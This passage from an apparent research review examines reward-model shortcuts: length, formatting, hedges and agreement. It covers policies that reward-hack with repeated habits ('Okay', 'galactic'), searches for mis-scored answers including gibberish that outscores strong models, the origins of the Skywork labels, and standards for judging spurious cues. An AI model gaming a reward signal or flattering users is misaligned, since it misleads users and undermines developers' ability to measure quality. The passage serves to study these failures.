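They also tested a published length correction of the kind that Shinoda and colleagues applied to FsfairX. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of open-ended prompts. That figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. The researchers therefore recommend testing any correction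 with best-of-n or reinforcement learning, on at least two policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

### Retraining on the exploits

A developer who has found several shortcuts might add examples of them to the preference data and retrain the reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a reward model for counselling that they had trained on preferences derived from psychologists' annotations.

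The policy's score rose throughout training with the original reward model. On a separate counselling test, which another language model graded from 1 to 6, the policy reached 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60 percent of its replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. A second policy, trained to write stories with a different reward model, fell from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100 on a writing test. Almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

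Using "Okay" or a galactic setting doesn't make any one answer bad. Readers would object to the repetition, but a reward model that scores one answer at a time can't account for it. When the researchers let the counselling reward model see up to three of the policy's earlier replies in the same conversation, the test results still rose and then fell.

Some habits spread even though the reward model never scores them. The policy for stories writes out its reasoning first, but the reward model scored only the stories. The share of this reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from still grew from 1 to 59 percent. As with the goblins outside the Nerdy setting, a researcher who treated every new habit as a rewarded cue would have been wrong.

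To find exploits, Baldo and colleagues gave a language model 32 answers every five training steps and told it which ones had scored above the average for their prompt. The language model then described flaws that these higher-scoring answers shared. In counselling, it found 20 flaws, including asking several questions at once, restating at length what the client had just said, and explaining how a technique works without being asked. The training run that produced this list also deducted points for each flaw once the language model had described it.

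The researchers then built about 15,000 new preference pairs and added them to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the chosen reply had a high score and none of the 20 flaws, and the rejected reply had at least one. The retrained reward model ranked 78.6 percent of test pairs correctly, almost the same as the original's 78.5 percent. When the researchers trained a new policy against it, the policy's score rose and its results on the counselling test eventually fell, as before.

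A second search, with the retrained reward model, found 15 flaws. Baldo and colleagues describe these as mostly different from the first list, which seems fair, though at least six closely resemble earlier ones. Asking several questions at once appears under the same name on both lists. The language model's instructions named this flaw and excessive length as typical, which may partly explain why it found them.

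One of the new flaws is a reply as short as "Night." at the end of a conversation, which may be an overcorrection. Most of the 20 original flaws add words, so the chosen replies in the new pairs were probably shorter than the rejected ones, and the reward model could have learned to favour short replies. The researchers didn't test this, or rescore answers with individual flaws removed, so the flaws on both lists are best treated as candidates for rewriting tests. There is stronger evidence that quality fell under the retrained reward model than there is for why it fell.

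### Searching for wrongly scored answers

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning select for high scores, so they expose undeserved bonuses better than undeserved penalties. If a reward model penalises a useful caveat, the caveat becomes rarer, and few people notice its absence.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that searches for both good answers with low scores and bad answers with high scores. To find the good answers, REFORM starts from a policy trained to write answers of the preferred kind. At each step, it picks one of the policy's most likely next tokens that gives the answer so far a low score. The policy should keep the answer good while the selection lowers its score. To find the bad answers, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score.

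The search also includes a term meant to keep the text fluent, because searching for high scores can produce gibberish. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found meaningless text that Skywork-Llama-8B scored above GPT-5's answers.

The search scores unfinished answers, although the reward model was trained on complete ones. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that this is imperfect in theory, but it only affects which answers the search finds. They score each finished answer again and count a success only if a good answer scores below the rejected answer from the original pair, or a bad one scores above the chosen answer. They also had GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 check that the good answers were still good and the bad ones still bad.

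On two safety datasets, REFORM found wrongly scored good answers more often than random rewriting or the attribute-based edits of Jiang and colleagues. For bad answers, the three methods did about equally well. Each method had only one attempt per test example because of the cost, so the other two might match REFORM with more attempts. Still, the difference for good answers makes sense, because the edits come from a language model that has no information about this reward model, while REFORM uses the reward model's score at every token.

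REFORM produces a collection of errors but does not explain them. Pathmanathan and Huang say that explaining them would require further analysis of the collected answers. A researcher could compare the low-scoring good answers with ordinary good answers to the same prompts, look for words or habits that are more common in the low-scoring ones, and then remove these one at a time to see whether the score recovers.

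## What do the learned cues say about the preference data?

The cues that a reward model relies on are weak evidence about what people like. A reward model can learn a cue from data whose annotators didn't care about it, or inherit it from the language model it was built on. Several of the reward models in earlier sections were trained on the Skywork collection, in which people's ratings of the answers decided fewer than one label in ten.

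### Four possible sources

A reward model may learn a cue because annotators like the cue itself, as someone who skims may prefer lists. The cue may instead accompany quality in the sampled answers. If a stronger language model happens to write more lists, annotators will choose lists more often even if they ignore formatting. The base model, the language model that the developer turned into a reward model, may already have favoured the cue. Finally, several rules may fit the data equally well, as in the toy dataset of lists, so that chance differences between training runs determine which one the reward model learns.

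| Source of the cue | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators like it | The same annotators compare counterfactual pairs | They choose the version with the cue |
| It accompanies quality | The same annotators compare counterfactual pairs | They don't favour the cue, although answers with it won in the data |
| The base model favoured it | Train on the same data from another base model | The cue's effect on the score changes with the base model |
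| The data leave it undetermined | Repeat the training with other random seeds | The cue's effect changes from run to run |

The sources can combine. In the toy dataset, for example, a base model that already favours lists could lead the reward model to rely on them. A cue that varies with the base model may therefore still be partly due to the data, because enough separating pairs would have corrected it. The disagreements that Eisenstein and colleagues found were between reward models whose base models had different pretraining seeds, so they may reflect both of the last two sources.

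### Imbalances in the Skywork data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of their five cues in 2,500 answer pairs from the Skywork collection, which their reward models were trained on. They measured length in tokens and used GPT-4o to mark lists, jargon and vagueness. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent.

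A reward model that could detect only structure would minimise its loss by adding log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, to structured answers, by the same calculation used earlier for "Yes, you are right." A model that could detect only jargon would add 0.18 points for it. A model that recognises both structure and quality should add less than 0.64 points for structure if structured answers tend to be better, and more if they tend to be worse.

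The reward models' 89.5 percent skew rate for structure is higher than the 65.5 percent, but this doesn't show that training exaggerated the imbalance. Even a tiny bonus can produce a skew rate of 100 percent, and so could a bonus of exactly 0.64 points. The 0.64 points should instead be compared with the average margin between the two versions. If structure added 3 points on average, the reward model would be giving it far more weight than these labels justify.

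Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated, for the counterfactual pairs, how strongly the difference in a cue correlates with which answer wins. Averaged over the five cues, the correlation was −0.12 with the human labels and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so the reward models favoured the cues more than people did. The researchers describe the cues as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's. That overstates the contrast, because people strongly favoured structure and strongly disliked jargon, and these preferences largely cancel in the average.

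Jargon seems to be a cue that accompanies quality. It was slightly more common in the chosen answers of the training data, yet people mostly rejected it when little else differed. The reward models' preference for length is harder to explain. Length correlated about equally with the training labels and with the human labels on counterfactual pairs, where people usually preferred the shorter version. If the training labels didn't favour length, a simple imbalance in these data can't explain why the reward models chose the longer version so often.

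The cause may lie in other data. Two of the four reward models are GRMs, and Christian and colleagues report that the Gemma- and Llama-based GRMs they examined were trained on a mixture of 632,000 other preference pairs as well as Skywork's.

### Who chose the answers?

Most of the labels in the Skywork collection come from another reward model, though Bharadwaj and colleagues call them human preferences. The table is based on the breakdown in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which describes the collection.

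| What decided the label | Pairs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from ArmoRM | 59,539 | 73 |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10 |
| People's ratings of helpfulness | 7,221 | 9 |
| A rule about refusals | 6,709 | 8 |

Liu and colleagues also list the last group as human-annotated, but its annotations record whether a prompt is harmful and whether an answer refuses. The developers converted these labels into preferences by favoring the refusal when the prompt is harmful and the other answer when it is harmless. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version of the collection with about 77,000 pairs, so its shares may differ slightly.

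The 65.5 percent therefore mostly describes ArmoRM's choices. ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. Because this selects the extremes, even a modest bonus in ArmoRM's scores could leave a clear imbalance in the labels.

In the formatting tests described earlier, ArmoRM strongly favoured bold text but was neutral on lists. Structured answers may have won because they also contained bold text. They may also have been better. Half of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled are mathematics problems, where numbered steps could easily appear alongside a correct solution. Asking people to relabel the 2,500 pairs would show how much of the imbalance comes from ArmoRM.

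Liu and colleagues also noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters above those from models with 70 billion. They suspected a bias, so they lowered the small model's scores by 0.1 before deciding which pairs to keep. This changed which pairs entered the collection but not which answer won within a pair, so any bias in those labels remained.

These figures don't describe Skywork's newer reward models, which Fein and colleagues tested. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), those models were developed from a collection of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of which people and AI systems curated together.

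### Rewards before and after training on one dataset

Comparing a reward model before and after it learns from a dataset helps show what that dataset contributed. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEAL* with two small reward models from OpenAssistant. Both had learned from the same three datasets, and the second had also learned from HH-RLHF. (The second appears to be the DeBERTa model from earlier sections.) GPT-4 Turbo marked each text in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets of the training, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted

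r(t) = α + β₁f₁(t) + β₂f₂(t) + … + error,

where fᵢ(t) is 1 if text t has feature i and 0 if it doesn't. The constant α is different for each prompt, so it absorbs the arbitrary constant in that prompt's scores. Each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the other marked features stay the same.

The coefficient for harmlessness was −0.85 before training on HH-RLHF and 2.09 afterwards, on a scale where scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. HH-RLHF is the likely source of the reward for harmlessness, since the earlier model had none. The reward for eloquence must have come from somewhere else, because it was there before training on HH-RLHF and fell afterwards. A regression can't show that harmlessness itself raises the score, because any unmarked feature that accompanies harmless answers, such as a particular way of explaining a refusal,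 would count towards the 2.09.

Revel and colleagues also found that the second model scored the rejected answer higher in 26 percent of the pairs, even though it was trained on this dataset. The earlier model did so in 43 percent. Some disagreement is normal, given how often annotators disagree with each other. Both models scored the rejected answer higher in 18 percent of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label in only 34 percent of those pairs, compared with 86 percent of the pairs where both models agreed with the label. The researchers attribute part of the mismatch to noisy labels. That is plausible, but GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models could also share a bias that people lack, and finding out would require new human labels.

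### Preferences differ between datasets

Researchers can analyze preference data without a reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on each of seven preference datasets. A separate language model first turned each answer into a vector (an embedding). The autoencoder then described the difference between the two answers' vectors with 32 features, about four of which were active for each pair. GPT-5 named each feature from five examples. A second model checked the names on 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped names that didn't match the features' activations.

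A dataset's measurable preferences are the features on which the two answers in a pair differ, and its expressed preferences are the features that predict which answer wins. The table lists some expressed preferences, with the change in the probability of winning when an answer has the feature, in percentage points and adjusted for length. PRISM is a dataset of conversations about contentious subjects, and the Reddit data come from users' votes on comments.

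| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
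| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Formatted answers tended to win across the datasets, but many other preferences changed direction. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone did well in Chatbot Arena, but in PRISM it was the most strongly disliked of the features compared across datasets. Developers commonly mix these datasets, which gives the reward model contradictory labels for the same cue. The preference it learns may depend on how many pairs come from each source, or on whether it can predict from the prompt which kind of annotator probably judged the pair.

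The HH-RLHF result suggests a stronger source for the hedging penalty than Zhou and colleagues' phrase counts. A difference of 14 percentage points, for example between 43 and 57 percent, would justify a penalty of about 0.28 points, compared with 0.1 from the phrase counts. However, this feature includes answers that avoid the question, which deserve to lose.

The sustainability label is misleading, because the annotators were rejecting irrelevant answers. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked. The annotators also don't seem hostile to the environment, since three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalise the topic, even in answers to someone who wants to reduce their energy use.

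The analysis is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, but they also tested one feature by changing the labels. In Chatbot Arena, voters often preferred an answer that complied with a toxic request to one that refused. A reward model trained on these votes ranked only 8.9 percent of the safety examples in RewardBench 2 correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing. After the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that most strongly activated the refusal feature, a new reward model reached 46.2 percent, and its accuracy on other subjects didn't change significantly. The votes were clearly a cause of the poor safety result. But as with the label swaps in *SAFER*, the new model may have learned only the wording of refusals.

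Annotators can express a preference about a feature only if the answers they compare differ in it. PRISM's answers come from 21 language models and differ in tone, style and whether they refuse. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers meant to reflect different values, so the answers differ more in content and less in style. A reward model trained only on Community Alignment would get fewer corrections to whatever style its base model favoured. Developers can check which features vary between answers before paying for any labels.

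### Which features training on UltraFeedback promotes

Another approach is to train on a preference dataset in a way that shows which features the training changes. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, did this with a policy, so their results concern reward models only indirectly. They left two Gemma 2 models unchanged and trained a small added network that could strengthen or weaken the sparse features in one layer. They trained it on a version of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, that ArmoRM had scored.

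The added network raised the share of active features about style, such as list formatting and punctuation, by 155 percent in the smaller model and 256 percent in the larger one. It lowered the share of features about ethics, safety and honesty, which the researchers call alignment features, by 44 and 54 percent. To find out which changes mattered, they switched off the network's effect on one group at a time and measured the loss on the preference pairs, where lower is better.

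| Condition | Loss, 2 billion parameters | Loss, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| All feature changes | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the smaller model, switching off the style changes undid 58 percent of the improvement, while switching off the alignment changes undid 1 percent. In the larger model, the figures were 21 and 6 percent. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that presentation serves as a proxy for quality in training.

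The smaller model's results support this better than the larger one's, where more than half of the improvement remained with both groups switched off. Features for correctness or relevance may belong to neither group, so the experiment compares style with ethics and honesty, not with quality as a whole. The training also damaged the models. The larger one went from solving 76 percent of GSM8K problems to solving none, so its results are doubtful evidence of what ordinary preference training would promote. Since ArmoRM scored the answers, some of the promoted style may again reflect ArmoRM's biases.

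### Familiar writing styles

Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn to favour the writing style of the language models that wrote the answers in their preference data, which would explain the model-style correlations described earlier. For individual language models, these correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size, some positive and some negative. Squaring them suggests that style is associated with roughly 1 percent of the variation in score rankings on average, and 4 to 16 percent in the strongest cases.

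Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because DeBERTa also favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. DeBERTa appeared in 2023, a year before Qwen2.5, so its training data can't have contained that model's answers. Perhaps Qwen2.5-7B assigns high probability to clear, well-organised answers, which reward models would favour whoever wrote them. The correlations also pool 4,800 answers to 2,400 prompts, so the arbitrary constants may distort them. A better test would correlate the difference in style between the two answers to each prompt with the margin.

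### What the base model contributes

The clearest evidence of inheritance is the contrast described earlier between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, over words such as "freedom" and "love". To compare the base models themselves over a whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues gave each token the score

½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models assign to it as an answer. A positive score means that the second model favours the token more. The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would ever write from dominating the list. For the question about the greatest thing ever, they compared every Gemma 2 model with every Llama 3 model up to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 comparisons, "freedom" leaned more towards Llama than "love" did.

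Checkpoints of the reward models show the inheritance fading early in training. With Skywork's data, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed quickly and stopped changing about a third of the way through. Using a different preference dataset made little difference. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 preference pairs. Few pairs depend on the contrast between love and freedom, so inheritance is probably weaker for cues that vary in many pairs, such as length.

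The Skywork V2 reward models allow a rougher comparison for those cues, because they share a training procedure but have different base models. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter versions based on Llama and Qwen both penalised hedges and very long solutions. But the Qwen-based version lost almost twice as much accuracy on the long solutions, while the Llama-based version followed users' wrong suggestions more often. The shared data could explain why the effects have the same direction in both models, while the differences in strength could come from the base models or from chance, since each model was trained only once.

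Reward models may inherit some of their preference for bold text from their base models. When Christian and colleagues compared the smallest Gemma 2 model with a Llama model of similar size, the token that Gemma favoured most relative to Llama was the pair of asterisks that starts bold text, rather than "Love". This fits the much higher score that a Gemma-based reward model gave "LOVE" in bold. But FsfairX, which is built on Llama 3, also strongly favours bold text. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained without any formatted examples had only a weak preference for bold text, so most of the preference came from the data, at least in that experiment.

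## When is a correlated feature a shortcut and when a real preference?

Whether a correlated feature is a shortcut or a real preference depends on how it should affect the score, and no single rule determines that for every feature. A controlled rewrite can show that adding a list raises the score by a point, but not that the list should have had no effect. If numbered steps help people follow a recipe, a reward model that gives no credit for them is wrong.

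To call a cue a shortcut, a researcher therefore needs a standard for what the score should have been. There are at least four candidates:

- **Invariance:** the score should stay the same when only the cue changes.
- **Choice:** the reward model should prefer the version that people choose on the same controlled pairs.
- **Informed choice:** it should prefer the version that people would choose with more time or information.
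- **Durability:** the cue should still make answers better once a policy produces it on purpose.

Invariance is a suitable test only for cues that never matter, such as triple spaces between words. For most stylistic cues, people's choices are a better guide, unless the cue itself biases the person choosing. If the reward model will be used to train a policy, durability is also worth checking.

### Invariance

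The equation r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)), which defined a reward model that doesn't rely on a cue, goes back to Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021). *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* calls this property counterfactual invariance. Its great advantage is that nobody has to judge the answers. A script can add triple spaces to a thousand answers, and every change in score counts as an error.

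Veitch and colleagues also prove that invariance can help when the accidental link between a cue and the label changes between training and use, but the text still affects the label in the same way. Under certain conditions, the invariant model that does best in training is also the best invariant model in use. For labels that depend on the text, as preference labels do, one condition is that the link is "purely spurious", meaning that once the accidental link is accounted for, the parts of the text that the cue doesn't affect are enough to predict the label. Applying the theorem therefore requires already knowing that the cue doesn't matter.

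Veitch and colleagues' example of product reviews shows how invariance can fail. A shop wants to predict how many readers will find a review helpful, and doesn't want the prediction to change when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!" But an enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review, which really is more helpful. A model that ignores everything enthusiasm affects has to ignore the extra detail too. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge which of these links is spurious.

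*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang and colleagues) treats several cues, including length and agreement, as shortcuts from the start. In one of its datasets, the planted phrase is "Yes, you are right.", and the user always suggests the correct answer and then admits to being unsure. The phrase is therefore true every time it appears. A hesitant user might well find it useful, but an invariant reward model would not reward it.

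### Necessary but not sufficient

Changing only the cue is a fair test when the cue is irrelevant to the right answer, but many cues are relevant. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) explain the difference with two text classifiers. One decides whether a film review is positive. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name doesn't change whether the review is positive, so the classifier should ignore the name. The other decides whether one sentence contradicts another. If the first sentence describes a sum that grows over time and the second claims that it "will not grow", the contradiction depends on the word "not". The classifier should react to that word, and goes wrong only if it predicts a contradiction whenever the word appears.

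Joshi and colleagues describe this difference with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

The director's name has a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS). The word "not" has a high PN and a low PS, so it is necessary but not sufficient. The researchers define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, and they admit that this arguably makes every feature in language somewhat spurious. Spuriousness in this sense is not a reason to ignore a feature.

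For a reward model, answer length is more like the word "not" than the word "Spielberg". Suppose that 100 long answers have each beaten a short rival. Cutting the long answers to their rivals' length makes 70 of them lose, mostly because they now lack instructions or caveats, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 0.7. Padding the short answers to the original winners' length makes only 5 of them win, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.05. A good reward model would lower most scores after the cuts and raise few after the padding, because long answers contain information that short ones don't have room for, but length alone doesn't supply it.

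The probability of necessity (PN) of length also depends on how someone shortens the answer. Joshi and colleagues show the same thing for word overlap, using the inference from "The doctor was paid by the actor" to "The actor paid the doctor". Changing "actor" to "teacher" in the conclusion breaks the inference, but changing "The actor" to "An actor" doesn't. Similarly, deleting a caveat can make an answer worse, while deleting filler usually doesn't.

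To test reliance on a necessary feature, a researcher has to keep that feature fixed and vary the rest of the text, so the result depends on what else varies. Joshi and colleagues tested a classifier on sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. It was right on 93.6 percent of such pairs from the ordinary test data, but on only 56.2 percent from a purpose-built set with rarer grammar. Some of the errors on that set may reflect trouble with the grammar rather than reliance on shared words. A test that compares padded and useful answers of the same length has the same weakness, because a reward model could fail it by not recognising the useful content.

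Joshi and colleagues also found that removing a necessary feature from a classifier's hidden states made the classifier significantly worse. The same thing may have happened when Fein and colleagues nulled agreement in reward models, which then lost more useful agreement than harmful agreement.

### The same cue on different prompts

The value of a cue, such as a list, depends on the prompt. Let v(x) be the number of points a list should add to the reward on prompt x, and let e(x) be the number it does add. Invariance requires e(x) = 0 on every prompt, but it is more sensible to require e(x) = v(x).

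Suppose a list is worth 1 point in a recipe and −1 in a condolence note, where it would seem cold. A reward model that ignores lists is invariant to them, but its score is off by 1 point on both prompts. A reward model that always adds 1 point for a list scores the recipe correctly and the note 2 points too high. Whether a reward model has a "list bias" therefore depends on the prompt. Invariance is still useful on prompts where a list adds no value (v(x) = 0), but someone has to identify those prompts.

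### Choice

People's choices on controlled pairs are the obvious source for v(x), and Bharadwaj and colleagues use them as the standard in the five-cue study. People then decide what matters on each prompt, and their choices can overturn a first impression. For example, the reward models' preference for structure looks less like a bias because people shared it.

Annotators' choices can also suggest how large a bonus should be. If 80 percent of annotators choose the version with a list for a given type of prompt, the Bradley–Terry model implies a margin of log 4, or about 1.4 points. A reward model that adds 5 points for the list still scores the version most annotators chose higher, so it passes a test that checks only which version scores higher. But it could also rank a wrong answer with a list above a correct answer without one.

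This standard requires deciding whose choices count. Movva and colleagues found that jokes made people more likely to choose an answer in some datasets and less likely in others, so a bonus for jokes could be right for one group and wrong for another. A harder problem arises when a cue makes people misjudge the answer, because the reward model can then match their choices perfectly and learn their mistake.

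### Informed choice

Informed choice addresses this problem by treating a label as evidence of what the annotator wants, though a quick judgement may get that wrong. If an annotator picks an answer and then learns that its main claim is invented, few people would insist that the original choice showed the annotator's real preference.

The two standards are likely to disagree about advice on personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which a Reddit community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They read a reply that approved or disapproved of what that person had done. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and the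 other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

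| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Approval made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. They still rated the approving replies higher, trusted them more and, in the live chat, were about 13 percent more willing to use the chatbot again. In an exploratory analysis of messages to the other person, 50 percent of participants who received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who received disapproval.

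A reward model that favours approval here would be right under the choice standard but probably wrong under informed choice. The experiments don't test the second judgement directly, because nobody gave the participants more information and asked them again. Each participant also received only one kind of reply, whereas an annotator compares two replies and might notice that one is flattering.

Another weakness of the live chat is that the disapproving chatbot criticised every participant, including any who had done nothing wrong, so part of the difference may come from unfair criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence because the community had judged the person to be at fault.

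People may change their minds about a sycophantic reply only if they know how readily the chatbot approves. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply did not significantly change its effect on their judgement. According to Stanford University (2026), users couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable, perhaps because it rarely told them outright that they were right and used neutral, academic language. In an earlier preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy. A researcher could test this by showing participants that the same chatbot also sides with the other person in the conflict, and then asking which reply they prefer.

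More time to compare answers doesn't always lead to better judgments, however. Someone with a pan on fire needs to read "Turn off the heat and cover the pan." Given an hour, the same person might prefer a full page on grease fires, which would be useless during the fire. Annotators should have more time to judge how well an answer serves its user, who may have very little time to read it. Researchers also risk claiming to know what informed people would choose without asking any.

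### Durability

A cue can be a good sign of quality until a policy learns to produce it. Suppose half of all answers cite a source, and 80 percent of those are correct, compared with 50 percent of the rest. An annotator who can't check the facts is right to prefer the answers with citations. Now suppose a policy adds a citation, real or invented, to every answer without improving any of them. The share of correct answers is still 65 percent, but since every answer has a citation, citations no longer help anyone find the correct ones.

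*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) similarly describes the usual intuition that spurious correlations involve features that are useful in the training data but unreliable in general. Whether a feature stays reliable matters especially for reward models, because training a policy on the score changes how often the feature appears and what it correlates with. For example, if a policy always gives its answers the top confidence rating, as Leng and colleagues' policy seems to have done in two tests, readers can't use the rating to spot doubtful answers.

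But a cue that people do like can also fail this standard. A joke may improve one answer but soon becomes annoying if it appears in every answer, as with the "galactic" stories described earlier. The reward model isn't wrong to favour the first joke, so developers may do better to change how they train the policy, for example by penalising repetition across answers.

The result can also depend on the policy. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used best-of-n with an ordinary preference model, which compares answers in pairs instead of scoring each one. As n rose from 2 to 32, harmful answers to harmful prompts rose from 32.8 to 42.1 percent, while refusals of harmless prompts fell from 7.4 to 5.8 percent. A large bonus for refusal wording would have lowered the first figure and raised the second. This is weak evidence about other reward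 models, which have different training data, but it suggests that not every reward model gives refusals a bonus.

### Letting a language model decide

Developers sometimes leave the choice of legitimate features to a language model. Srivastava and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a question with example answers and had it name five attributes that determine quality. They call these causal attributes and assume that the true reward depends on nothing else about the answer, and that this relationship would stay the same with a different labeler or source of answers. Their general examples of causal attributes are factuality and relevance, and their examples of spurious ones include length, formatting and politeness.

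The list in their published example is different. A user asks for a table of two possible causes of global warming, and the attributes have these weights:

| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 |
| Completeness | 0.25 |
| Clarity | 0.20 |
| Format | 0.15 |
| Conciseness | 0.10 |

Format and conciseness make up a quarter of the total, although the paper generally treats formatting and length as spurious. The list is sensible because the user asked for a table. A feature can be spurious in general but legitimate for a particular prompt, so a developer can't permanently sort features into spurious and legitimate ones.

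A written list is useful because people can read it and object to it. However, the language model sees example answers before it names the attributes, so it may describe how those answers happen to differ. In this example, an answer gets credit for acknowledging that global warming has other causes, which only the chosen answer does. Perhaps a good answer needs that caveat, but a language model that hadn't seen the answers might not have listed it.

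In the five-cue study, language models used as judges favoured sycophantic answers far more often than people did, so a list of attributes from such a model might count validation as a form of helpfulness. Better benchmark results can't rule this out. With Gemma 2 as the base model, training on the attributes raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2 to 87.8 percent, but accuracy on held-out pairs from the original preference data went from 74.6 to 74.0 percent. A developer could check the list by asking people, before they see any answers, what matters for each kind of prompt.

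### Are annotators' choices the only standard?

Someone could object that a reward model is meant to predict what people choose. On this view, if people choose responses that validate them, those responses are better, and researchers who call validation a shortcut are imposing their own taste.

Even if this objection is correct, the reward models in the five-cue study would still be flawed, because they also departed from people's choices on length, jargon and vagueness. The objection also doesn't account for people failing by their own standards. For example, an annotator who wants the more accurate answer may pick one that contains an invented fact.

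Answers also affect people who don't get to choose them. For instance, the Chatbot Arena voters who preferred answers to toxic requests didn't represent the people those answers might harm. Fully informed users might make the same choice, so informed choice solves this problem only if it also includes other people's interests.

The objection is right about matters of taste. If people still prefer lists after reading both versions carefully, and nobody is worse off, a researcher has no grounds for calling that preference an error. The objection is also a fair warning about the study of personal conflicts, which treats willingness to repair a relationship as a good outcome, because some participants may have had good reasons not to apologise.

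*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers' reply to a letter about their study, accepts that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. An adviser, an editor and an assistant should not agree with the user equally often. The study compared the chatbots with people who had no stake in the conflict, and the reply calls any single baseline imperfect. An annotator therefore needs to know the role as well as the prompt before deciding how much agreement is right.

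### The standards applied to five cues

The table combines these arguments with the test results from earlier sections. Where no direct test is available, it gives the most likely verdict.

| Cue | Invariance | Choice | Informed choice | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | Unsuitable where lists help, as in recipes | Reward models roughly match people, who usually choose structured answers | Probably depends on the prompt | Steps keep their value in instructions, but lists in every answer don't |
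| Length | Unsuitable if shortening removes content | Reward models in the five-cue study choose longer answers too often | Useful detail should win and padding should lose | Useful detail keeps its value, while padding never had any |
| Hedges | Unsuitable, because a hedge can warn readers about a wrong answer | Unclear for annotators who have no reference answer | Most tested models fail by preferring wrong answers without a hedge | Hedges stay useful only if the policy uses them more when it is more likely to be wrong |
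| Agreement | Reasonable for wrong suggestions on questions the model can answer confidently, where several models fail | Reward models favour it about as often as people, but often on different pairs | Approval of users who are in the wrong would probably lose | Agreement with every user tells none of them whether they are right |
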